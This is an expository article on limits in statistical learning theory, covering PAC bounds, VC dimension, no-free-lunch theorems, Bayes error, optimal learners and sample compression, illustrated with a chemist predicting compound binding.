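# Epistemic invariants in statistical learning theory: the limits on learning that more data or more compute cannot change

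## What it means for a limit on learning to be fixed

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. A learner is any procedure that takes in observations and returns a rule for predicting new cases, whether it is carried out by a computer program, a laboratory or a person. The field grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and by Leslie Valiant in 1984. Many of its theorems guarantee a minimum level of performance for a particular method with a given amount of data. Others set limits that hold for every possible method, including those not yet invented.

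*Epistemic invariant* is a convenient label for such a limit, though not an established term. Researchers write of lower bounds, irreducible error or non-identifiability, depending on the case. In *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2019) used "invariant" in nearly the opposite sense, for something that aids learning. Their "statistical invariants" are quantities that a learning machine computes for the problem at hand and then preserves while it minimises its error. Vapnik and Izmailov (2020), in *Complete statistical theory of learning*, state that methods that use these invariants need fewer training examples than standard ones.

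### A learning problem

Suppose a chemist wants to predict whether a compound binds to a certain protein without testing it. For each compound the chemist has some measurements, such as its charge and whether it contains particular chemical groups. These are the *input*, x. The *label*, y, is 1 if the compound binds in a laboratory test and 0 if it does not. The compounds come from some source, say a supplier's catalogue, and each combination of input and label turns up with some probability. The chemist does not know this probability distribution, P, but has a sample of n compounds, picked independently from the same source, each with its test result.

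The learner also needs a *hypothesis class*, the set of candidate rules. If we record twenty yes-or-no features of each compound, the class could contain every rule of the form "it binds if it has these features and lacks those". A rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion. The *risk* of a rule is the probability that it is wrong about a new compound from the same source.

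No learner can guarantee a perfect rule from a random sample. The sample might consist of near-copies of one example, and even an ordinary sample misses rare cases. The usual guarantee therefore has two tolerances, δ and ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's risk is within ε of the lowest risk of any rule in the class. This is called *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct".

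To calculate how many compounds that takes, assume for now that some rule in the class makes no errors (the *realizable* case). A bad rule, one with risk above ε, agrees with all n test results with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and so at most e^(−εn). Summing over all |H| rules in the class, the chance that at least one bad rule agrees with all n results is at most |H|·e^(−εn). This bound is at most δ once n reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For 3.5 billion rules, with ε and δ both at 5 percent, 500 compounds are enough. The number is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the class size.

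Without the assumption of an errorless rule (the *agnostic* case), 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² compounds, or about 20,500, are enough for the corresponding guarantee. Both this figure and the previous one are sufficient, but a better argument might lower them. The *sample complexity* is the smallest number with which some learner can meet ε and δ on every problem allowed. Establishing it also requires a *lower bound*, a proof that no learner can do this with fewer. Counting rules doesn't work for infinite classes, so their size is measured by the VC dimension, the number of compounds in the largest set that the class can label in every possible way.

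### Where the error comes from

The risk of the rule that a learner finally returns is a sum of four parts:

risk = Bayes error + shortfall of the class + error from finite data + error from imperfect optimisation

*Bayes error* is the risk of the best possible prediction from the given inputs. The shortfall of the class is the gap between that and the best rule in the class. Error from finite data comes in because the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample is usually not the rule with the lowest risk. And the computer may not even find the rule with the fewest mistakes, if the search is long and someone stops it early. With invented numbers: the best possible prediction errs on 8 percent of compounds, the best of the 3.5 billion rules on 11, the rule that fits the sample best on 15, and the rule the program returns on 16. The four parts are then 8, 3, 4 and 1. (Now and then the optimisation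 part is negative, because the rule from an unfinished search happens to do better on new cases.)

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split for neural networks but measures optimisation error on the training sample. The split therefore gives an upper bound on the risk instead of an exact sum.

Each part of the error has a different remedy. More data shrinks the error from finite data, and a longer search shrinks the optimisation error. A richer class shrinks the shortfall, but Bottou and Bousquet explain in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that it also increases the error from finite data and the computing time. They distinguish "small-scale" problems, where the examples run out before the computing time does, from "large-scale" problems, where the computing time runs out first. In a small-scale problem, the computer has time to reduce the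 optimisation error almost to nothing. In a large-scale problem, more compute also reduces the error from finite data, because the learner can get through more of the examples it already has. Searching more accurately can waste computing time. Of the four optimisation methods that Bottou and Bousquet compared, the ones that adjust the rule after each example were the worst at minimising training error but gave the best predictions on a fixed time budget.

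More data or compute cannot reduce Bayes error. For example, many compounds come in two mirror-image forms, and a protein may bind only one of them. If the measurements leave out handedness, both forms have the same x but different labels, so every rule that assigns one label to each x is wrong about one of the two. Recording handedness would remove this error, which otherwise remains however many compounds are measured.

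Measurement noise has a similar effect. According to *Balancing Data Quantity and Quality*, a paper on training data for drug discovery, repeat measurements of a compound's activity differ by about 0.3 log units, a factor of two, even in one laboratory with one protocol. Across protocols the noise is probably much larger. Suppose a compound is labelled "binds" whenever its measured strength passes a cut-off, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 log units. A compound whose true strength is 0.1 log units above the cut-off will then fail the test about 37 percent of the time, and no rule can predict when. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a framework for predicting how well compounds dissolve, includes the same argument for a numerical target, where even a perfectly specified model cannot get its typical error below the standard deviation of the measurement noise. A lower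 reported error calls for caution, because the data may be cleaner than assumed or test results may have leaked into the training set.

Only part of this error is set by the problem. Approximation error depends on the learner's choice of hypothesis class, and optimisation error depends on the program and the machine. The candidates for an invariant are therefore Bayes error and any part of the finite-data error that no learner could have avoided.

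### For every algorithm, a problem

A guarantee in learning theory has the form "there is an algorithm that succeeds on every allowed problem". An epistemic invariant is the negation of such a guarantee: for every algorithm, there is an allowed problem on which it fails.

The order of the words matters a good deal. "There is a problem on which every algorithm fails" is a much stronger statement, and in the realizable case it is false. Take any one problem for which a perfect rule exists. Some algorithm ignores the data and always returns that very rule. It is useless everywhere else, of course, but on this problem its risk is zero. What a lower bound excludes is an algorithm that copes with the whole family of problems. (Bayes error does come in the stronger form. With P fixed, no rule has a lower risk, not even one supplied by somebody who knows P exactly.)

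The best-known statement of the "for every algorithm" kind is the no-free-lunch theorem. It applies to any algorithm that learns yes-or-no labels from fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs. For each such algorithm, there is a distribution for which a perfect rule exists, but on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a rule with risk of 1/8 or more. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) turned the textbook proof into one that a computer checks step by step.

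An invariant is always relative to a set of possible worlds, and a smaller set has a different invariant. This is why the theorem is consistent with the chemist's figure of 500 compounds. That figure assumes that one of 3.5 billion particular rules is correct, while the theorem allows any labelling of the inputs. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million different inputs, so by the theorem, even with 500,000 tested compounds, every algorithm still does badly on some problem.

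The limit depends on two more things. One is the *access model*, which is how the learner gets its information. So far the chemist has taken whatever compounds the catalogue supplied. A chemist who chooses which compound to test next, or who alters the protein and observes what happens, faces a different limit.

A limit on learning also depends, sometimes heavily, on the standard of success. PAC learning requires a single bound to cover all distributions at every sample size n. In the realizable case, the best achievable worst-case error then shrinks in proportion to the VC dimension divided by n. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the worst distribution may be different for each n, whereas a real source of data stays the same as the sample grows. They asked instead how fast the error falls for each fixed distribution, with constants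 that may depend on the distribution. For realizable problems, trivial classes aside, they proved that exactly three answers are possible: the error falls exponentially, like 1/n, or at a rate that can be arbitrarily slow.

The chemist's class is finite, so it is one of the exponential cases. If r is the smallest non-zero risk among the 3.5 billion rules under a fixed P, the chance that any faulty rule survives n tests is at most |H|·(1 − r)ⁿ. The PAC bound still holds, but it describes the worst distribution for each n, under which some faulty rule has a risk of only about 1/n. Some classes even have exponential learning curves without being PAC learnable.

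Holding the distribution fixed as the sample grows does not always weaken the limit on learning. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who learns what price to charge from a sample of buyers' valuations. Earlier impossibility proofs relied on distributions with only two possible valuations, and any one of those, held fixed, has an exponentially fast learning curve. But if the only assumption is that the best achievable revenue is finite, then for every algorithm and every rate, however slow, some fixed distribution keeps the algorithm from doing better than that rate.

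### What more data changes

"More data cannot change this limit" has more than one meaning. For sample complexity, more data does help the learner. Under the chemist's realizable guarantee, 500 compounds bring the risk to 5 percent, 1,000 to 2.5 percent and 5,000 to 0.5 percent. The sample complexity is a curve of this sort, giving the fewest examples needed for each ε. A larger sample moves the learner along the curve but does not change the curve itself. A better algorithm can bring the number of examples a learner needs closer to this minimum, but never below it.

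More data does not reduce Bayes error. In the invented example, the error remains 8 percent even with infinitely many compounds.

*Non-identifiability*, where two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, also survives infinite data. Say the protein has two pockets, and the test reports only whether the compound has stuck. If "it binds in pocket A" and "it binds in pocket B" predict the same readings, any algorithm receives the same data in both worlds and answers in the same way, so in at least one of the worlds it is wrong at least half the time. An image of the compound sitting in the protein would settle the matter at once. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, puts such cases at the bottom of a five-level scale of feedback, as those where no data helps. (Zhao's leading example, whether a computer program ever halts, fits rather badly, since a program that does halt eventually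 shows it.)

Noise alone is different from this, though people easily confuse the two. Zhao gives the case of two coins, one that lands heads 49 percent of the time and another that does so 51 percent of the time. Telling which coin one has with 95 percent reliability takes about 6,800 flips, but it is always possible. The same is true of the noisy binding test if its errors average out to zero. Whether noise sets a permanent limit depends on the standard of success. It sets a minimum error for predicting the *next reading*, however much data there is, but a chemist who wants the compound's *true* strength only needs more measurements.

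In other tasks, the data contain the answer but no known method can extract it in reasonable time. Someone who sees many messages together with their encrypted versions may have enough information to work out the cipher, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast algorithm can do so. Zhao notes that unlimited computation would remove this obstacle. It differs from the other limits in the table in that respect, and also because it rests on assumptions that are still unproved.

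| Kind of limit | What it fixes | Does more data help? | Does more compute help? | What does help | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample complexity | Fewest examples for a given ε and δ | Yes, along the curve; the curve stays put | Only up to the curve | A narrower set of possible worlds; chosen observations | Proved |
| No free lunch | No learner succeeds on all problems | Not until the sample covers much of the input space | No | A prior assumption that fits the task | Proved, with a computer-checked proof |
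| Bayes error | Lowest risk possible from the given inputs | No | No | New inputs, a less noisy instrument | Proved as a floor; its size in a real task is an estimate |
| Non-identifiability | Which hypotheses the observations can separate | No, if it is of the same kind | No | An experiment, a different instrument | Proved for a stated model |
| Computational hardness | Time needed when the data suffice | Sometimes | Yes, though perhaps an impossible amount | Extra information, such as the key to a cipher | Mostly conjectured |

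## VC dimension and the fewest examples a learner needs

The chemist's figure of 500 compounds came from counting rules, and most hypothesis classes have too many rules to count. "The compound binds if its charge is above t" gives a different rule for every real number t, so even this simple class is infinite. We can still estimate t well enough for most purposes from a modest sample, because nearly all of those rules agree with one another on any given set of compounds. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted the different ways the rules can label a finite set of points, instead of counting the rules themselves.

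### Shattering

A hypothesis class *shatters* a set of k points if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label the points 0 or 1, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The *VC dimension*, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class need not shatter every set of size d.

A threshold rule labels everything above t as 1 and everything below it as 0. Choosing t can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0, so d = 1. An interval rule labels everything between two limits as 1 and everything else as 0. Intervals can label two points in all four ways, but no interval labels the outer two of three points 1 and the middle one 0, so d = 2.

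In the plane, a half-plane rule labels points on one side of a straight line 1 and points on the other side 0. Such rules can label the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but they cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen. If one point lies within the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Half-planes therefore have d = 3, and half-spaces in k dimensions have d = k + 1.

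The chemist's class, in which a rule requires, forbids or ignores each of twenty features, has d = 20. It shatters a set of twenty compounds in which each compound lacks exactly one feature, a different one each time. For any labeling, a rule that requires only the features missing from the compounds labeled 0 rejects those compounds and accepts the rest. No set of twenty-one compounds can be shattered. Shattering one would take, for each compound, a rule that rejects only that compound. The rule would need a condition on some feature that this compound fails and the other twenty meet. Because there are only twenty features, two of these twenty-one conditions must concern the same feature. They can't be identical, since each compound fails its own condition and meets the other's. They can't be opposite, since a third compound would have to meet both.

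The VC dimension is often close to the number of adjustable numbers in a rule, but not always. For example, the rules "label x as 1 if sin(ax) is positive" have one adjustable number, a, and infinite VC dimension.

### From infinitely many rules to a few labellings

Once a set has more than d points, the class misses at least one labelling of it, and once the set is much larger than d, the class misses nearly all of them. The Sauer–Shelah lemma puts a ceiling on the number that remain: a class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most

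C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

ways, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of n. This sum is never more than (n + 1)ᵈ. For half-planes and 100 points, the ceiling is 166,751 labellings, out of about 10³⁰ conceivable ones.

This extends the earlier counting argument to infinite classes. The argument bounds the chance that some rule with risk above ε fits all n examples by luck. Such a rule will probably make at least εn/2 mistakes on a second sample of n compounds from the same source. Suppose the two samples are pooled and the 2n compounds are split at random into two halves. For any one pattern of at least εn/2 mistakes, the chance that they all land in the second half is at most 2^(−εn/2), because each mistake has at best an even chance of doing so. The rules can produce at most (2n + 1)ᵈ patterns on the pooled compounds. The chance that any rule with risk above ε fits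 the first sample is therefore at most (2n + 1)ᵈ · 2^(−εn/2), up to a factor of two. The first factor grows like a power of n while the second shrinks exponentially, so the bound falls below δ once n is of order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

A similar argument covers the agnostic case, where even good rules make mistakes. The aim there is *uniform convergence*, meaning that the error rate on the sample is close to the true risk for every rule in the class at once. If every rule's sample error is within ε/2 of its risk, the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample has a risk within ε of the best. In the worst case, this takes on the order of d/ε² examples, a known result that Waknine (2026) restates in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*. Waknine also proves that this rate extends to rules that predict a number, such as binding strength, where the counterpart of d depends on how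 small a difference in the prediction matters.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis published their theory of uniform convergence in 1971, and Valiant defined PAC learning in 1984 without reference to it. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth joined the two in 1989, and in the same year Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved that the number of examples has to grow with d. The outcome is sometimes called the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, states it as a list of equivalent conditions on a class of yes-or-no rules:

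- the VC dimension is finite;
- uniform convergence holds;
- some algorithm PAC learns the class in the realizable case;
- some algorithm does so in the agnostic case;
- every algorithm that returns a rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample does so, in either case.

Surprisingly, if some algorithm can learn a class, so can every algorithm that fits the sample best. So if this simple method fails on a class, every cleverer one fails too. A cleverer method can still need fewer examples, as shown below, and may need much less computing time.

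### Why no learner can do better

A lower bound on the number of examples must hold for every learning algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. The proof makes the learner's error depend on the labels of points that rarely appear in the sample.

Suppose a class shatters 101 points. One common point has probability 0.92, and the other 100 rare points share the remaining 0.08 equally, so each has probability 0.0008. The common point has a fixed label, and a separate fair coin flip decides the label of each rare point. Because the class shatters the set, some rule in the class has no errors however the coins fall, so the problem is always realizable.

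A learner now receives n labelled examples. A particular rare point is absent from the sample with probability (1 − 0.0008)ⁿ. If it is absent, its label depends on a coin flip that left no trace in the data. Whatever the learner predicts for it, by whatever method, is wrong half the time. Errors on unseen rare points alone therefore give an expected risk of at least

100 × 0.0008 × ½ × 0.9992ⁿ = 0.04 × 0.9992ⁿ.

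This is 4 percent with no data, 2.7 percent after 500 examples, and 1.8 percent after 1,000. It stays above 1 percent until about 1,730 examples.

The 1.8 percent is an average over all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings the coins could produce, so at least one labelling gives 1.8 percent or more. For every learner, then, there is a problem whose labels are fixed in advance and on which that learner does at least this badly.

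The argument holds however much computing time the learner has. It holds even if the learner knows the class, the 101 points and their exact probabilities, uses randomness, and returns a rule from outside the class, because the labels of the unseen points are independent of everything the learner has. A smaller class that does not shatter the rare points would help, because the label of one rare point could then carry information about the label of another.

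PAC learning is about the probability of a high risk, which can be bounded here using the average risk. The rare points contribute at most 8 percentage points to the risk, so a few unusually bad samples cannot account for the average. For the average to reach 1.8 percent after 1,000 examples, the risk must exceed 1 percent at least 11 percent of the time. A learner with 1,000 examples therefore cannot guarantee a risk of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

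The number of examples grows in proportion to d/ε because we can choose a new distribution for each ε. If the rare points share a probability of 8ε, the same calculation gives about 0.17·(d − 1)/ε examples. If the distribution is held fixed instead, the expected error, 0.04 × 0.9992ⁿ, falls exponentially with n, in line with the fast learning curves that Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues found for such distributions.

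*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives the two classic lower bounds for the realizable case. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that a learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples when ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100. The bound of Blumer and colleagues, ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ), does not depend on d. It reflects how many examples it takes to see a region of probability ε at least once. If two rules differ only in that region and the sample misses it, the learner can only guess between them.

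For the chemist, with ε and δ both at 5 percent, the lower bound of Blumer and colleagues is 57 compounds. No learner succeeds with fewer, and at least one succeeds with 500.

### Twice the data or four times

Leaving constants aside, the number of examples needed is

(d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case, and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

In both the realizable and agnostic cases, greater confidence requires few extra examples, because the bounds depend on δ only through its logarithm. But halving ε doubles the number of examples needed in the realizable case and quadruples it in the agnostic case. For the chemist, reducing ε from 5 to 2.5 percent raises the number of compounds needed for the agnostic guarantee from about 20,500 to about 82,000.

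The difference comes from what counts as evidence against a rule. In the realizable case, a single mistake eliminates a rule. A rule with risk ε makes a mistake about once in 1/ε examples, so a rule with half the risk takes about twice as many examples to eliminate. In the agnostic case, every rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. The random fluctuation in an error rate measured on n examples is of order 1/√n, and it must be smaller than ε for the comparison to be reliable. Halving the fluctuation takes four times the data. Similarly, it takes about 6,800 flips to tell apart the two coins that land heads 49 and 51 percent of the time, but about 27,000 for coins at 49.5 and 50.5 percent.

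The agnostic lower bound also relies on rarely seen points. Sutherland explains that each point's label is now noisy and only slightly more likely to be 1 than 0, or the reverse, so seeing the point once or twice reveals little about which label is more likely. For every learner, some distribution then gives at least a 1-in-64 chance that the excess risk, meaning the risk above that of the best rule in the class, is √(d/(320n)) or more. With d = 101, an excess of 1 percent remains possible up to about 3,150 examples, and an excess of half a percent up to about 12,600.

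One might suppose that the fourfold price is a price for noise. It isn't always. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, studied the case in which every input has one definite label but the true labelling rule lies outside the class. Here a learner can memorise every example it has seen, and no repeat of it will ever contradict the memory. The outcome depends on the *diameter* of the class, K, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. If K is infinite, at least order log(1/δ)/ε² examples are still necessary. To a learner, the labels of endlessly many unseen points can look just like slightly biased coin flips, even if each label is perfectly definite. If K is finite, the cost falls to order 1/ε, times a factor that grows with the cube root of K. (In the chemist's class, the rule that accepts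 everything and a rule that accepts a single combination of features disagree on about a million inputs, so the cube root is about 100.)

### Learners that reach the bound

In the realizable case, the lower bound contains the term d/ε, while the upper bound from the Sauer–Shelah lemma contains d·log(1/ε)/ε. For decades, it was an open question whether the logarithm came from a weakness in the proof or whether learners really needed the extra examples. A learner does need them if it fits the data with an arbitrary consistent rule, that is, any rule in the class that makes no mistakes on the sample.

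A small example shows how this happens. A catalogue has 100 compounds, each equally likely to be drawn, and the class contains the rule "none binds" and, for each compound, the rule "only this one binds". The VC dimension is 1. Suppose that none actually binds. A poorly chosen but consistent learner always predicts that only the first untested compound in the catalogue binds. Its risk stays at 1 percent until every compound has been drawn, which takes about 520 draws on average instead of about 100. The extra factor is roughly the logarithm of 100.

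A learner can reduce its risk by splitting the sample into three equal blocks, fitting one consistent rule to each, and taking a majority vote. The vote is wrong about a compound only if at least two of the three rules are wrong about it. In the example, with 400 draws, the perverse learner has an average risk of about 0.85 percent if it fits one rule to all the draws, and about 0.4 percent if it fits a rule to each third and takes the majority vote.

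Hanneke was the first to remove the logarithm for every class, building on a voting scheme by Hans Simon that had reduced it to a factor that grows extremely slowly. The method recursively selects overlapping parts of the sample, trains a consistent rule on each, and takes the rules' majority vote. The proof uses pairs of rules in which the second is trained on data that the first did not use. If the first rule has a high risk, many of the second rule's training examples lie in the region where the first errs. The second rule is right about all of those examples, so it is probably right about most of that region, and the two rarely err together.

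Simpler learners took longer to analyse. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Majority-of-Three* that a majority vote of three rules achieves the best possible order of *average* error, and that a single consistent rule can't in general. They conjectured that the vote also achieves the best bound with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved this in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, using a short argument found with some help from a language model. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the vote is at most 10⁷·(d + log(1/δ))/n, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

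The agnostic case was settled in August 2026, up to constants, by Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. Write L* for the risk of the best rule in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner returns a rule with risk at most

L* + 7·10⁸ · ( √(L*·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n ).

The formula combines the two rates. If L* is zero, only the last term remains, and halving the error takes twice the data. If L* is well above zero, the square root dominates for large n, and halving the excess error takes four times the data. In the invented figures for the chemist, the best rule errs on 11 percent of compounds. With 20,000 compounds, and leaving out the constant, the square root is about 1.1 percent and the last term about 0.1 percent, so the chemist needs about four times the data to halve the excess. A matching lower bound with a smaller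 constant holds for every learner, including those that use randomness or return a rule from outside the class. Choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample comes close to the optimal rate but misses it by logarithmic factors, most noticeably when L* is small.

The new learner builds on a method for predicting one hidden label among n labelled compounds. Only two complete labellings are then possible, one with a 0 in the gap and one with a 1. All 2ⁿ labellings can be pictured as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in a single label. A prediction method picks one end of each edge in advance. At the corner that represents the true labels, it makes one mistake for each edge on which it picked the other end. Mathiasen and colleagues proved that one can choose the ends so that, at every corner at once, the number of mistakes is at most ρ + 120·√(dρ) + 7202·d,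 where ρ is the number of mistakes that the best rule in the class makes on those labels. Earlier work by Philip Long had 15ρ in place of ρ, which gives a chemist no useful guarantee if the best rule errs on 11 percent of compounds, because 15 times 11 percent is more than 100 percent. The learner then averages such predictions over growing portions of the sample. It is infeasible to run on a computer, since it takes the first suitable set of choices from a list of all of them on a cube with 2ⁿ corners, but it shows what can be learned from the data when computation is unlimited.

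### What "up to constants" leaves open

These theorems settle how the cost grows. If d doubles, every learner needs about twice as many examples in the worst case, and no future algorithm will change that. They are much less informative about how many compounds to order. For the chemist's class, with d = 20, no errors in the best rule, and ε and δ at 5 percent, the proven figures are these:

| Result | Compounds | Meaning |
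|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of Blumer and colleagues | 57 | No learner can do with fewer |
| Counting the 3.5 billion rules | 500 | Enough for any consistent rule |
| Optimal learner in Pabbaraju | about 4,600 | Enough for a vote among specially built predictors |
| Classic VC bound, as in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | about 18,100 | Enough for any consistent rule |
| Majority of three, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | about 4.6 billion | Enough for the vote |

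The third row comes from *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026), which proved that 9.64·(D + log(2/δ))/ε examples are enough for problems with any number of labels. Here D is a generalization of the VC dimension, and the two are equal when there are only two labels. The rate is the same as for the majority of three, but the constant is about a millionth as large.

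The last row looks absurd, and as a description of the vote it is. A majority of three can err only where two of its members err, so its risk is at most half the sum of theirs. From that and a simple count of the rules, about 2,350 compounds are enough for the chemist. The 4.6 billion reflects rough steps in a proof that had to cover every class at once. Taken at face value, the optimal guarantee for the vote overtakes the classic guarantee for a single rule only when ε has more than 500,000 zeros after the decimal point. The agnostic bound is in a similar position. With a constant of 7·10⁸, the excess risk it allows the chemist falls below 100 percent only after some 16 billion compounds, although twenty features permit only about a million different inputs. (A variant of the theorem has 2·10⁸ and a slightly larger logarithm, which does not change the picture.)

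Nobody knows the true constants for general classes. Using knowledge of the particular problem usually helps, as the count of 3.5 billion rules does here. The lower bounds are loose too. For 101 shattered points and a risk of 1 percent, the formula of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues gives a minimum of only 313 examples, while the direct calculation above shows that 1,000 are not enough.

### Learning as compression

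Another explanation of why a small VC dimension makes learning possible has its own unsolved problem about the role of d. Suppose two measurements place each compound at a point in a plane, and the compounds that bind are those inside some rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. In a large sample, at most four of the compounds that bind determine the smallest such rectangle containing them all: the leftmost, the rightmost, the highest and the lowest. Someone who receives only those four can redraw the rectangle and recover the label of every other compound in the sample, including the ones that don't bind.

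A *sample compression scheme* consists of a compressor and a reconstructor. The compressor receives the whole labelled sample and passes on at most k of its examples, possibly with a few extra bits, where k does not depend on the size of the sample. The reconstructor uses what it receives to produce a rule that is correct on the entire sample.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986 and proved that compression implies learning. The rectangle example shows why. Once the four examples are chosen, the other n − 4 play no part in drawing the rectangle, so they are a fair test of it. If the rectangle's risk is above ε, it classifies all of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−4). As with the chemist's rules, adding up this probability over every way to pick up to four of the n examples bounds the chance that the learner ends up with a rectangle whose risk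 is above ε. With ε and δ both at 5 percent, about 480 examples are enough, even though there are infinitely many rectangles.

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked the converse question, whether every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that order d examples suffice. About thirty years after the original question, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff found the first bound for general classes that doesn't depend on the sample size, but it is exponential in d.

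*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that every class of VC dimension d compresses to O(d² log² d) examples plus O(d log² d) extra bits. An AI system found the proof. Most of the retained examples need no labels. They are used to sort the rules of the class into groups that agree on all of these examples. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, there are few such groups. Both parties agree beforehand on an order for the rules, and the first rule in each group represents it. About d·log d further examples, with their labels, determine each representative's weight in a vote that labels the whole sample correctly.

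The compressor finds suitable unlabelled examples in rounds. Each round except the last adds on the order of d·log d examples and raises the entropy of the weight over the groups (a measure of how evenly the weight is spread) by at least a fixed amount. The entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of groups, so there are at most on the order of d·log d such rounds, and together they add at most on the order of d² log² d examples. The last round adds a larger batch, also at most on the order of d² log² d.

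The constants are large here too. For d = 4, the VC dimension of the rectangles, the constants in the proof allow the scheme to keep up to about 77 billion examples, although four are enough. The theorem also does not lower the number of examples needed for learning, because a scheme of this size guarantees learning from roughly d²/ε examples, and the voting learners already achieve d/ε. The theorem is interesting because it links learning to explanation. If a class of rules can be learned, then for any set of observations that fits one of the rules, however large, a limited number of the observations is enough to recover the rest.

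Whether order d examples are always enough, as conjectured, is still unknown. Some classes do need d examples, and Cai and colleagues report that no class of yes-or-no rules is known to need more, as long as the examples keep their labels. Within weeks, Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved a size bound, again exponential in d, for *proper* schemes, in which the reconstructor must return a rule from the class itself rather than a vote. Chernikov lists the linear bound for ordinary schemes as unresolved. When there are infinitely many possible labels, Pabbaraju shows that some learnable classes need a number of retained examples that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, so no fixed number is enough for them.

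## Why every learner needs prior assumptions

The bounds so far compare a learner with the best rule in a chosen class. Suppose the chemist instead allows every possible labelling of the 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes-or-no features. This class shatters the whole set of inputs, so d is 1,048,576, and the lower bound on the number of examples becomes the no-free-lunch theorem.

### No free lunch

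The proof is the coin-flip argument from the lower bound, with all combinations of features equally likely. A learner that has seen at most half of the combinations is wrong about half of the rest on average, so some fixed labelling gives it an average risk of at least 1/4. Risk never exceeds 1, so if p is the probability that the risk is at least 1/8, then 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, and p is at least 1/7. Sutherland (2024) points out in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* that the bad distribution depends on both the algorithm and the sample size. The same algorithm may do well on that distribution with more data.

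David Wolpert's 1996 version of the no-free-lunch theorem averages over all labellings instead of looking for one on which the learner does badly. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a form of it by counting. If the learner has seen m of N inputs, 2^(N−m) labellings agree with everything it has seen. Exactly half of these give any particular unseen input the label 1, so whatever the learner predicts there is wrong under half of them. Wolpert counts only errors on inputs outside the sample, and explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that including inputs from the sample would reward a learner for repeating its own data.

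Some learners are better than others in almost any particular world, even though all are equally good on average over all labellings. For example, one learner might fit one of the chemist's 3.5 billion rules to the data, while a contrarian does the same but predicts the opposite for every untested compound. Wolpert's average is the same for both. But if one of the rules is correct, 500 compounds bring the first learner's risk down to 5 percent, while the contrarian is wrong about nearly every new compound.

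The average comes out equal because it gives every labelling the same weight, and nearly all labellings have no pattern. A plain table of labels takes 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than one labelling in 2^48,000 has a description shorter than a million bits, so the average is almost entirely over worlds in which there is nothing to learn. Sutherland quotes a website's claim that the theorem "calls the whole of science into question", and answers that the world is not uniformly random and that experience shows some classes work better than others. The theorem does rule out learning from data alone, so something besides the data has to favour some labellings.

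### What an assumption is worth in examples

We can measure the value of such a preference in examples. Suppose that before seeing any data the chemist fixes a language in which strings of bits describe rules. At most 2ᵏ rules have a description of k bits, so 2ᵏ can take the place of |H| in the earlier bound for a finite class, ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-bit rule that fits all the data then has a risk of at most ε once

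n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With ε at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, a consistent rule of 100 bits needs (69.3 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 7,230 examples, and a rule of 10,000 bits needs about 693,000. Each additional bit adds about 69 examples, so a chemist who has good reason to discard half of the candidate rules needs about 69 fewer tests. For a full table of labels, the formula gives 73 million examples, far more than there are inputs, so the bound is necessarily useless without an assumption.

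The chemist does not need to know k in advance. If no description is the beginning of a longer one, the sum of 2^(−k) over all rules is at most 1. Each rule can then have a share, δ·2^(−k), of the permitted chance of failure. The bound then holds for every length at once, and the best choice is the shortest rule that fits.

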